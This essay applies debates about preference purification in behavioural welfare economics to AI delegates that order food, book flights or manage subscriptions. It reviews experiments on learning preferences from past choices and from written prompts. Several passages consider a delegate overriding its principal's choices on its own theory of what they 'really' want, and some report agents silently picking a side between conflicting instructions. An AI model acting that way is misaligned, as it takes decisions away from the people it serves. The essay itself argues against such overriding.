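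Infante and colleagues also discuss a method that is closer to what a delegate does. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician has the patient's conflicting answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The method fits the answers with a model that allows for two distortions, misweighing probabilities and giving losses more weight than gains. It then removes both distortions and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

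Omar's delegate could try something similar by estimating how much the time of day affects his orders and correcting for it. But the estimate would only measure the difference between his morning and night orders. The delegate would still have to decide whether to correct toward the vegetables he orders in the morning or the fried chicken he orders at night. The physician's method avoids this difficulty by taking expected utility theory as the correct standard, but there is no comparable standard for what Omar should eat.

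### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification depends on a mistaken view of the mind. Their argument starts from the requirement that purified preferences stay the same in every frame. If Omar's purified preference also changed with the hour, the delegate couldn't use it to decide which orders to correct. Thaler and Sunstein assume that purified preferences are this stable, but they don't defend the assumption.

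The stability cannot come from the outside world either. The calories in fried chicken are the same at midnight as at breakfast, but the standard is meant to be Omar's own judgment about dinner, which can change. So there must be something in Omar that would reach one complete and consistent ranking if nothing interfered with his reasoning. Infante and colleagues call this the inner rational agent. They say purification treats a person as a perfectly rational decision-maker trapped inside a psychological shell that gives it faulty information and fails to carry out its decisions.

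Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *'On the Econ within'* that purification proceeds as if this were true, although no psychological theory supports it. They say they don't accuse economists of believing it literally. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation just as much as irrational ones do. Purification explains irrational choices by the shell but assumes the rational agent without explaining it.

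Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that slow, reflective thinking could serve as that agent and produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself. It evolved later than fast, automatic thinking, and Kahneman describes it as supporting automatic thinking on difficult problems.

Psychologists can also explain choices in the cafeteria without mentioning mistakes. Customers pay more attention to prominent food, and so give its appeal more weight. Calling one way of distributing attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Hunger may also make the taste of fried chicken more vivid to Omar at night, as it seems to have done with snacks for the office workers who ordered them late in the afternoon. That would fully explain his orders and still leave open which of them, if any, were wrong.

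Errors of reasoning may still cause frame-dependent choices, even if nobody can yet describe correct reasoning. Infante and colleagues respond with a thought experiment. An ordinary customer called Joe chooses whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. The question is whether SuperReasoner's choice would still depend on the display.

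He knows how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula for combining health and enjoyment into a single value, and in that case he can't settle the choice by reasoning. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and following that inclination violates no principle of sound reasoning. Even a perfect reasoner's choices can therefore vary with the frame, so Joe's inconsistency is not enough to show that he made an error.

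Hausman doesn't think that sound reasoning guarantees a ranking of every pair of options, though a defender of purification could insist that a rational person must have one. If SuperReasoner had to rank every pair, he would have to invent part of the ranking when his reasons ran out. Nobody could know what he would invent, and it would be strange to claim that Joe had held the invented preference all along.

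The Allais gambles also show that a model can describe a pattern in people's choices without identifying an error. A model with distorted probabilities fits these inconsistent choices well, because it can give extra weight to the step from a 99% chance of winning to certainty. The physician's method would treat the distortion as a mistake and remove it. But the experimenter has told these people the probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them correctly, so the distorted probabilities fit their choices without being what they believe.

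Leonard Savage, who developed an influential version of expected utility theory, at first made the inconsistent Allais choices himself. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered lottery tickets, considered what he preferred on the tickets whose prizes differed between the gambles, and reversed one of his choices. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think his particular reflections led to the uniquely correct answer. Someone else could reflect just as carefully and reverse the other choice. If that is right, a delegate can't discover what Omar would decide on reflection merely by reasoning well on his behalf, because the reflection may create the preference.

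Infante and colleagues allow a modest version of the physician's method. An economist whose model gives everyone a single home has to assign one to people who have two, and may do so without claiming that it is their true home. They call this regularization. A physician may likewise make a patient's conflicting answers consistent to reach a decision. By the same reasoning, a delegate that couldn't reach Omar before the deadline could use a rule to decide what to order, provided it didn't present the result as his real preference.

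### When "mistake" is a fair word

People can still make mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy markets in which competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, consumers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to call these choices mistakes, because it seems safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same energy.

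Suppose Omar pays his energy supplier $20 a month plus 20 cents a unit, and another supplier charges $5 plus 25 cents. If he uses 250 units a month, he pays $70 and could pay $67.50. His delegate can identify this mistake without a theory of his personality, but it needs to know how much energy he uses, because his present tariff would be cheaper at 400 units.

The example works because price is the only difference between the options and everyone prefers a lower price. If the cheaper supplier had terrible customer service, or if Omar cared that the more expensive one used only wind power, price alone would not determine which tariff was better for him.

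His dinners raise the same difficulty. Almost everyone agrees that vegetables are healthier than fried chicken and ice cream, but people disagree about whether health should decide every dinner, and a ranking by healthiness can't settle that. The delegate has a much better case for stepping in when he overpays. If he bought the chicken and the ice cream separately for $19 when the same restaurant offered the identical meal for $16, the delegate could order the cheaper one.

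### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied to the critique by denying that purification needs an inner rational agent, and *'On the Econ within'* responds to him. Suppose Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts show that Joe cares more about his health and appearance than about the pleasure of sweets, and so prefers fruit. We can reach this conclusion without imagining someone inside Joe who weighs everything up. His reply is attractive because people often judge what their friends really want in this way.

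Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe in more detail. He cares about his health and appearance, but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about keeping their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets having eaten the cake. In the cafeteria, he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Anyone who says that Joe truly prefers fruit has to explain why he reasons correctly at the mirror and incorrectly in the cafeteria.

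Asking Joe which setting best represents his true self would raise Bernheim and Rangel's problem of meta-choices again, since his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

The two-sided version of Joe is only a supposition, though, and whether people have regrets in both directions is partly an empirical question. Omar's delegate could check whether he does. If Omar often cancels fried chicken in the morning and never cancels vegetables at night, that is some evidence for Hausman's interpretation. It isn't strong evidence, because Omar may simply look through his orders in the morning. He may also regret each chicken dinner a little and still not want to give them all up.

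Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify such a setting. An experimenter could ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Both methods seem unbiased, but for some pairs people systematically choose one option and put a higher price on the other.

### The Econ above

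Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that the inner rational agent is implausible but thinks purification has a better interpretation. Purified preferences could be the ones a person should have, and would have if rational, even if they don't already exist inside the person. Thaler and Sunstein use "Econ" for an imaginary species that always chooses well. On this interpretation, the Econ is a standard for people to meet.

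A detailed version of the proposal starts with everything Omar wants, believes and intends, and makes the smallest changes that would remove the inconsistencies. The resulting preferences are his purified preferences. Rationality here concerns only how his attitudes fit together, so the proposal doesn't depend on any claims about how his mind produced them.

Suppose Omar intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires ordering vegetables, knows that the choice is up to him, and orders fried chicken anyway. He then fails to intend what he believes is necessary for his own goal. Replacing the chicken with vegetables would make him consistent, but so would giving up the goal of staying healthy. Each repair changes one intention, so neither is obviously closer to the real Omar. (He may also believe, sensibly enough, that vegetables on most days will keep him healthy, in which case he was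 consistent to begin with.)

Defenders of the proposal can break the tie by appealing to the general knowledge that being healthy is usually good for people, which is a reason to keep the goal and change the dinner. Those who, like Hausman, treat preferences as evidence about well-being can make this argument because they can combine that evidence with other evidence, but it is unavailable to anyone who thinks that Omar's preferences alone determine what is good for him.

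Thoma objects that this kind of reasoning is fallacious. She grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people must have precise and consistent preferences. It doesn't follow that someone with vague preferences already has a precise set for others to measure, because there may be several permissible ways to make them precise. Suppose a person must choose between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near nature. If nothing in their attitudes settles how to weigh these features, rationality may require them to pick a flat and stick with it, but it doesn't determine which one.

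Omar may be in the same position if all he wants is to "eat reasonably well". Eating fried chicken once a month clearly fits that goal and eating it every night clearly doesn't, but no single extra chicken dinner seems to make the difference. Perhaps he ought to set a limit, but until he does, a delegate that holds him to two a week is choosing the limit for him.

Thoma expects two kinds of harm from false precision. First, planners may interfere when people aren't acting against their own interests, which reduces those people's autonomy at least slightly. Second, a planner who makes someone else's vague preferences precise has to favor one option, and is likely to choose it based on the planner's own values. She observes that classic discussions of nudging simply assume that consumers prefer the healthier option. There may be good reasons to favor health, but a planner who does so is no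 longer just deferring to what people want. Thoma would accept this only if it were done openly and under democratic control. A company's delegate is not under democratic control, and the company might want it to favor whichever dinner is more profitable.

Abrahamson offers a different defense in *Permissible preference purification* (2023). He accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context but denies that economists must stop using them as a standard. In his view, they should instead identify what in the person's decision-making causes the variation. The cause determines whether correcting the choice is permissible, and in some situations it supports a definite judgment about the person's welfare.

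This suggests asking why Omar's orders change. If he wrongly believes that the vegetable boxes sell out by evening, his night orders rest on a mistake he would want corrected. If he thinks more about enjoyment at night and more about health in the morning, both orders may reflect true preferences. The distinction seems sensible, but his order history records only the hour and the dinner, so the delegate would have to learn the reason from somewhere else, most obviously from Omar.

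### Four axioms that conflict

Lecouteux, a critic of the inner rational agent, later tried with Ivan Mitrouchev to state what each side assumes. Their *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2022) presents an impossibility result based on four axioms, and their *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023) sets the axioms out formally. They write *C*ᵧ for what a person chooses in context γ, and ≻ᵧ for what is better for the person in that context. A context is much the same as a frame.

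Under normative individualism, an option *x* can be better for Omar than *y* only if he chooses *x* over *y* in at least one context, and it must be better if he chooses *x* over *y* in all of them. Choice context-independence means his choices never vary with the context (*C*ᵧ = *C*ᵧ′). Normative context-independence means what is better for him never varies with the context (≻ᵧ = ≻ᵧ′). Under consumer sovereignty, whatever he chooses in a context is better for him in that context (*C*ᵧ = ≻ᵧ).

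If Omar ordered vegetables at every hour, the axioms would not conflict. Individualism would imply that vegetables are better for him in every context, so what is better for him would never vary and would always match his choice. This is why traditional economists didn't have to decide which axiom they cared about most.

But Omar orders fried chicken at night, so choice context-independence is false. Consumer sovereignty then implies that vegetables are better for him in the morning and chicken is better at night, which contradicts normative context-independence. Individualism can't settle the conflict, because he chooses each dinner in some context. The 2022 paper concludes that it might be impossible to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent behavior. This argument doesn't show that any particular approach is wrong, but we can use it to identify what each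 approach gives up.

*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) compares five approaches in this way, including two not yet discussed. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross measure a client's attitudes to risk in simple laboratory tasks and use the results to judge the client's choices elsewhere, for example about insurance. Kahneman's "experienced utility" is the sum of a person's pleasure and pain, measured as they occur. All five approaches have to allow for variation in people's choices, though Bernheim and Rangel use only the choices that don't conflict.

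| Approach | What it gives up once choices vary | What it implies for Omar's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein's purification | Consumer sovereignty, and arguably normative individualism | Whatever he would order without distortions, which they would probably take to be vegetables |
| Harrison and Ross's measured preferences | Consumer sovereignty | Whatever fits the preferences he showed in a controlled test |
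| Kahneman's experienced utility | Consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence, and arguably normative individualism | Whichever dinner gives him the better experience |
| Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice | A verdict on conflicting choices | No ranking |
| Sugden's opportunity approach | Normative context-independence | Whatever he chooses at the time |

The entries marked "arguably" are disputed because the methods may impose an outside standard. Thaler and Sunstein mean to respect people's own judgments, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that requiring those judgments to be consistent across contexts imposes the planner's standard. Kahneman's method needs a rule for adding up moments of pleasure, and the person may not accept that rule. Omar, for example, might care more about how he remembers the week than about the sum of its moments.

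In Harrison and Ross's approach, the adviser works for a client who has asked for help, so the adviser has the client's explicit consent to override the client's apparent choice. This matters for delegates because Omar, for example, has asked for help only with ordering, not with improving his diet.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism and replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, consumer autonomy. It allows deference to a choice only if the person knows about the irrelevant influences on it. If Omar has never noticed that the time of day changes what he orders, neither order automatically deserves deference. Knowing isn't enough, though, because someone can be fully aware of a weakness, wish to be rid of it, and still give in. A delegate should therefore show Omar the pattern instead of guessing what he would choose if he knew about it.

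### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, another of the critics, gives up on ranking Omar's dinners. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains Sugden's opportunity criterion, which ranks only sets of options. One set is better for the person than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a planner. He wants each citizen to be able to see that an arrangement is in their interest, and he thinks people can see that a larger set of options is, whatever they may later want from it.

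The criterion suits people who regard even their inconsistent choices as their own. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices. Omar could likewise tell his delegate that he knows he orders differently at night and would like it to stop treating this as a problem.

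The criterion is clear about some features of a delegate. A delegate that lets Omar change tomorrow's dinner until the kitchen starts cooking is better than an otherwise identical one that fixes the order at noon. Nor should a delegate hide fried chicken from him for his own good. But if Omar doesn't intervene, the delegate has to order one dinner, and the criterion doesn't rank a set containing only vegetables against a set containing only chicken, because neither includes the other. In a cafeteria, Joe settles this by choosing for himself, but Omar took on a delegate so that he wouldn't have to choose.

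The criterion also works poorly for requests for restraint. If Omar asks the delegate to block orders after eleven, he has fewer options that night, which the criterion by itself counts as a loss. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev raise the related concern that the approach doesn't address failures of self-control that people themselves acknowledge. They also doubt that it can distinguish skillful marketing, such as a baker's attractive window, from manipulation, such as scents that a supermarket uses to change shoppers' moods.

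Thoma thinks Sugden's criticisms of purification don't justify an alternative as radical as his. She begins with a dilemma for purifiers. If purified preferences are real states of mind, every frame-dependent choice shows weakness of will, which is hard to believe of people who choose inconsistently between the Allais gambles. If they are only what a person would want in other circumstances, they may be irrelevant to the person's actual interests. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but reading may still benefit an ordinary person.

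Thoma starts from what people care about and treats their preferences between options as conclusions about how to serve those concerns. Such a conclusion can be mistaken by the person's own lights, for example because it rests on a false belief. Where the person's concerns don't determine an answer, neither choice is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel's method is consistent with this view, since it discards clear mistakes and leaves options unranked where the remaining choices conflict. Thoma concludes that economists can therefore keep evaluating dinners as well as menus, if they accept that some pairs have no ranking.

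Thoma's position seems the most useful for a delegate, but applying it requires information that an order history doesn't contain. Omar's record would look the same whether he wanted to eat healthily and kept slipping or wanted a mixture and was getting it. His night orders serve his own aims in the second case but not in the first.

A delegate also has less excuse than a cafeteria director for deciding by itself which choices to treat as mistakes. Omar's delegate works for one person and can message him to ask. The director has to arrange the counter before the customers arrive, and she has to use the same arrangement for all of them. Much of the support for Thaler and Sunstein's claim that paternalism is unavoidable comes from that situation.

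### What a delegate may correct

An AI delegate should correct a choice only if it conflicts with a standard the principal has set or with an undisputed objective ranking that covers everything at stake. Price provides such a ranking when the same meal is offered at two prices, but healthiness isn't enough to rank two different dinners.

If Omar writes "vegetables from Monday to Thursday, anything on the other days", the delegate can order vegetables for Tuesday even though he has often ordered chicken at midnight. The rule counts because Omar is the principal, chose to set it, and can change it. It doesn't have to express his true self, and Infante and colleagues would rightly deny that it does so just because he may have written it in the morning. Similarly, when Ruth accidentally buys decaffeinated coffee and complains that she wanted ordinary coffee, she supplies the standard by which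 the purchase was a mistake.

A standard can also apply to a series of choices. Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?* proposes "values-based preferences" for people who acknowledge a problem with self-control. The test is whether their choices over time express a value they are committed to, and no single purchase is enough to determine that. If Omar's rule is "no more than two takeaways a week", his first fried chicken of the week isn't a mistake, and the delegate has nothing to correct until his third takeaway.

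The case is harder when Omar has set no rule but cancels his chicken on most mornings. The delegate should tell him about the pattern and ask whether he wants a rule. If it inferred a rule from the cancellations and started enforcing it, that would be purification again, because the standard would come from the delegate's theory of Omar.

This will sometimes leave people without help they would have welcomed. Someone who never gets around to answering may go on eating dinners they regret, when a bolder delegate might have improved their life. But that delegate would also take dinners away from people who were content with them, since their order histories might look the same. If Omar doesn't reply before the deadline, the delegate can fall back on a default that he has seen and can change. If the default is vegetables, the message should say that they were ordered by default because he hadn't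 chosen, not that they are what he really wanted.

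## Choosing between past choices and written instructions

Omar's rule about vegetables gave his delegate a standard that his order history couldn't supply. Most instructions leave more open than his did. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, a paper by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, gives the example of a traveler who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveler wanted to avoid but never ruled out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable.

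The agent might have inferred from earlier bookings that the traveler, Nadia, prefers short connections, because she has always paid a little more for them. But those bookings alone wouldn't show that she is paying for this trip herself and has to keep the cost down. A written instruction can in principle be as precise as its writer likes, whereas a few dozen choices usually fit many different preferences. But people may be better at choosing than at explaining how they choose.

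### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent learns more from people's past choices or from their written instructions. In early 2026 they recruited US adults online and analyzed results from 267, after excluding 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were uninformative. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, for example because one lottery was plainly better, and five were hard, for example because the average payouts were close.

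The other six pairs tested for inconsistencies like those in the Allais gambles. For example, people often prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%.

Participants then spent at least a minute writing a prompt, or instructions for an AI model, describing how they like to choose. They could look back at their choices while they wrote. Finally, they chose between the lotteries in 13 new but similar pairs. Two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these later choices. One had the participant's first 13 choices, and the other had only the prompt. Participants had a reason to write carefully, because either agent's decisions could determine their bonus. The experimenters didn't tell them that their later choices would test the agents, in case they chose whatever would make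 the agents look accurate.

| What the agent received | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is too consistent to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice out of thirteen. Much of what people chose was predictable without knowing anything about them. Compared with the agent that had no information, having a person's past choices added nine percentage points, and having their written prompts added six.

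An agent given just two past choices did as well as one given a prompt, if the choices came from the hard pairs or from the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to the 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the later ones, so the agent was using its data about as well as a conventional method would.

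### Why the prompts did worse

The participants' prompts could have contained more information. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt from each participant's 13 choices, an agent given that prompt did about as well as one given the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' prompts. Participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

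The experimenters repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar main results, with one exception. The prompts GPT wrote led to a match rate of only 71%, no better than the participants' own prompts. With Claude's prompts, GPT's match rate rose to 74%. Writing an informative description therefore seems to have been the difficult part for both GPT and people.

An AI-written prompt expresses an inferred preference, because it summarizes the participants' behavior and they had no part in writing it. It is easy to mistake for a stated preference because it is in words. If Nadia's agent writes "prefers short connections" in her profile, that is still an inferred preference. It becomes a stated one if she reads the sentence and adopts it, which is much easier to do with a sentence than with a list of 40 bookings.

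### Who gains from being represented by choices

The averages hide large differences between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and they tied for 27% (figures are rounded).

One of the clearest differences between the agents involved Allais-type patterns. Ellis and Huang counted how many each participant showed in the first round, from none to four. For the quarter who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. For each additional pattern, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for the prompt-based agent and 2.6 points lower for the choice-based agent. Their estimates imply that the prompt-based agent would match 77% of the choices of someone with no patterns and 61% for someone with four, compared with 78% and 68% for the choice-based agent.

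Ellis and Huang suggest that some people's preferences are harder to put into words. A person who follows expected utility theory only has to convey how much each sum of money is worth to them. Someone who departs from it must also describe how they treat probabilities, which they may never have thought about.

This matters for legitimacy because a delegate that relied only on written instructions would represent some people worse than others through no fault of their own. Three quarters of the participants showed at least one of these patterns. But they are also the people whose choices a defender of preference purification would most want to correct. If the reversals are mistakes, an agent might get part of its advantage by repeating them.

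In this experiment, repeating reversals probably explains little of the choice-based agent's overall score, since the standard economic model, which assumes expected utility, did just as well. It could still explain part of the advantage among people who showed many reversals.

### Choosing the wrong agent

Nadia may not pick the more accurate source if she decides which one represents her, though letting her decide might seem fair. When Ellis and Huang's participants made that decision, only 56% of those whose agents were not tied chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

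In 82% of cases, people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. On average, those who chose the prompt-based agent expected it to do better than the other, but it did worse for them. Those who chose the other agent were right on average that it would do better, but they greatly overestimated how much better it would do.

A company therefore can't treat Nadia's selection of a source as proof that it represents her accurately, though the selection still counts as permission. She is entitled to be represented by her own words even if they predict her choices less well, just as she may hire a lawyer who isn't the best available. But she should be able to see the difference, and a builder could show her what each agent would have booked for several of her past trips.

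### What the match rate rewards

In the lottery experiment, an agent that copies a person's bias gets a good match rate, while one that follows the person's considered view can get a poor one. Leonard Savage, who revised his answer to the Allais gambles after reflection, might have written a prompt telling an agent to follow expected utility theory. If he had then slipped back into his old pattern, the mismatch would have counted as a failure of the prompt, although he would have considered his own choices the mistake.

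Ellis and Huang acknowledge the problem and propose studying situations where people's words and choices conflict, for example because people give too much weight to immediate pleasure or want to make a good impression. They note that it may then be unclear what the person truly prefers. Their experiment took participants 27 minutes on average, so they made both sets of choices in much the same frame of mind. It would not have revealed a difference like the one between Omar's morning and midnight orders.

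The same limit applies to a study of office email, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), which asked 50 people to compare imaginary emails and say which they would rather have AI help with. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. When participants later ranked these four factors, urgency ranked highest, but it had no measurable effect on their earlier choices, while effort had a strong effect. A rule based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for one based on behavior.

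Lai and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that designers should learn from behavior rather than from surveys. Participants ranked effort (average rank 2.18) almost as high as urgency (2.06), and a ranking of four factors is much cruder than a written instruction. In their rankings, participants may also have been describing how an assistant should behave when they are short of time, which choosing between imaginary emails doesn't test.

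Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing people whose preferences they know. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, a paper they revised in 2026, simulated customers who divide a budget between two assets. Each asset pays out in one of two equally likely situations. A customer values the result as

*U* = *w* · *u*(better payout) + (1 − *w*) · *u*(worse payout), where *w* = 1/(2 + *β*).

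The function *u* reflects ordinary risk aversion, and *β* measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight a customer gives to the worse payout. If *β* is 0, both payouts count equally. If *β* is 0.5, the better payout has a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6.

Kim and colleagues showed three AI models up to 125 of a customer's choices and asked for recommendations on new budgets. The recommendations generally improved with more choices, but GPT learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. Gemini did best with customers who were strongly averse to disappointment, and Claude learned the widest range of preferences. How well a record of choices represents someone therefore depends on their preferences and on the model interpreting it. The customers in this study never make mistakes, so it can't show how a model should treat choices that a customer would regret.

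### Differences in skill at giving instructions

A delegate that relies on written instructions also makes people's results depend on how well they write them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write two sets of instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota, one for the buyer and one for the seller. If the agents failed to agree on a price, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. At a price of $19,500, the buyer would gain $2,500 and the seller $1,500.

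Everyone had the same goal, because the bonus depended only on these gains. Participants could run practice negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Measured personal characteristics, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17% of the variation between agents, and the wording of the prompts explained 63%. Bronevetsky (2026), summarizing a talk Imas gave under the same title, reports that using different AI models made little difference.

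Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Ellis and Huang's results are consistent with this, since prompts fell short of choices by less among people who were comfortable with AI. But learning from past choices would not necessarily help in a negotiation. A delegate that copied how a timid person had bargained would bargain timidly, even though the person may have wanted a delegate to avoid that.

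When an instruction doesn't cover something, the agent's own tendencies can determine what it chooses. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents running on 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop, without telling them what the customer cared about. Changes in ratings, prices, product order and labels such as "best seller" moved people's choices by about 4 to 10 percentage points, and some agents' choices by more than 90. If Nadia's instruction doesn't mention layovers, a label on the airline's website could determine whether the agent picks a flight with one.

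Written instructions make people take responsibility for what they write, an advantage that none of these experiments measure. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75% asked for honest reports if they had to specify what it should report for each roll, 50% if they picked example data for it to learn from, and 15% if they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

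This shows that people will convey by example what they would hesitate to spell out, so an agent that learns from examples may act on something its principal would disown. The participants who used example data picked from three prepared sets, so the result doesn't show that people's real records contain wishes they would be ashamed to write down.

### When the two sources conflict

Ellis and Huang report that Claude's predictions from the choices differed from its predictions from the prompt in 25% of cases. Each case had only two options, so when the predictions differed, exactly one was right. Together with the match rates of 74% for the choices and 71% for the prompt, this implies that both predictions were right in about 60% of all cases, only the choice-based one in 14%, only the prompt-based one in 11%, and neither in 15%.

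When the two sources agreed, they were right four times out of five. When they conflicted, an agent that always followed past choices would have been right 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. If the agent had asked participants whenever the sources conflicted, and they had given the answers they later chose, it would have been right 85% of the time overall. Each participant would have had to answer about three questions in thirteen.

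Agents that receive both past choices and written instructions usually decide for themselves which to follow. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference may reflect how the companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation. Nadia's travel app could therefore follow either her instructions or her habits, depending on which model it used.

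*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to daily life. It gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests and a simulated phone with a record of 3,051 past events for one invented user. An agent could infer some of the missing details from the record, such as the user's usual restaurant, but had to ask for others, such as how many people were coming to dinner. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but got every detail right in only 48% of the tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that it could learn only from the user.

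In one failure that closely resembles the flight example, an agent had to book a round trip without being told the dates, and it accepted the dates the app had already filled in.

In 11 of the tasks, the request contradicted the user's habits, for example when someone who normally took cheap rides asked for a premium one. The agents matched the user's wishes less well in these tasks than in the benchmark as a whole, although they were no worse at operating the apps. When the user's preferred option was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. They seem more likely to ask when they meet an obstacle on the screen than when a request conflicts with what they know about the user.

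An agent can even ask fewer necessary questions when it has a longer record of the user's behavior. When Ning and colleagues gave one model more of the user's history, it inferred more details correctly but asked only 21% of the necessary questions, down from 34%. Agents asked more questions when told to clarify a request before starting. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, asked for 85% of the details it needed from the user, up from 26%, but more than half of its questions were unnecessary.

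Models also have trouble when a user's statements conflict. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on conversations in which a new message implicitly contradicted an earlier one. On average, the models identified the conflict only 20% of the time. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), five small and mid-sized models received opposing instructions. They acknowledged the conflict when asked about it directly, but often completed the task without mentioning it and frequently favored one side.

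Sometimes the record of what the user said is wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors. The user didn't respond and instead asked when their passport expired. The assistant's memory software still recorded a preference for author-read audiobooks, and a model later cited "your preference" to justify a decision. An agent that compared this entry with the user's purchases would find that the purchases conflicted with a preference the user never stated.

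### Using both sources

An AI delegate should learn from both past choices and written instructions, and treat a conflict between them as a reason to ask the principal. It can learn from choices what the principal forgot to mention or couldn't put into words, and from instructions what has changed since those choices and which habits the principal would rather not continue. To compare the two, the delegate has to store them separately and record where each entry came from, so that its own suggestions and summaries of behavior aren't mistaken for the principal's words.

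An instruction that clearly addresses the present case takes priority over past choices, and the delegate doesn't need to ask about it. If Nadia writes "I know I normally avoid long layovers, but take the cheapest flight this time", she has resolved the conflict herself. If she writes only "Buy the cheapest flight", she may not have considered layovers. If the cheapest ticket costs $1,100 with a 19-hour layover and another costs $1,240 with a three-hour one, the delegate should show her both and point out that she has usually paid more for a short connection.

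Showing her the two itineraries is better than asking how much she values her time, because she may not have a settled answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as report them. In its study of sweater shopping, some participants who were unsure about a feature saw examples before they answered.

Not every conflict justifies an interruption, and the agent should consider the stakes when deciding whether to ask. Asking about conflicts also will not catch every error. In about 15% of the lottery cases, both sources pointed to the same wrong choice, so an agent that asked only when they conflicted would have gone ahead without a question. With a nonrefundable ticket, Nadia could catch such an error only if she saw the itinerary before the agent paid.

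## Checking endorsement and deciding when to ask

A person's past choices and written instructions can both suggest a preference that the person would rather not have. Jonas has told the AI delegate that manages his subscriptions to keep the ones he uses and to remove advertisements when that doesn't cost much. He watches short videos for about two hours every night, so the delegate infers he would want the ad-free version of the video app, which costs $40 a year with no refunds. If Jonas saw the offer at eleven at night, he would probably take it. But he has been trying to watch less, and advertisements are usually what make him put the phone down.

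The delegate needs evidence that the user endorses the preferences it has inferred, and neither his viewing record nor his instruction provides that evidence. The delegate can ask him, but his answer may be unreliable, and he took on a delegate partly to avoid such questions.

### Approving of what one wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of such conflicts in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the more specific desire for a certain first-order desire to move one to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel addicted patients' craving for a drug but doesn't want to take the drug. Endorsement is closest to a second-order volition, since it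 means approving of being guided by a preference.

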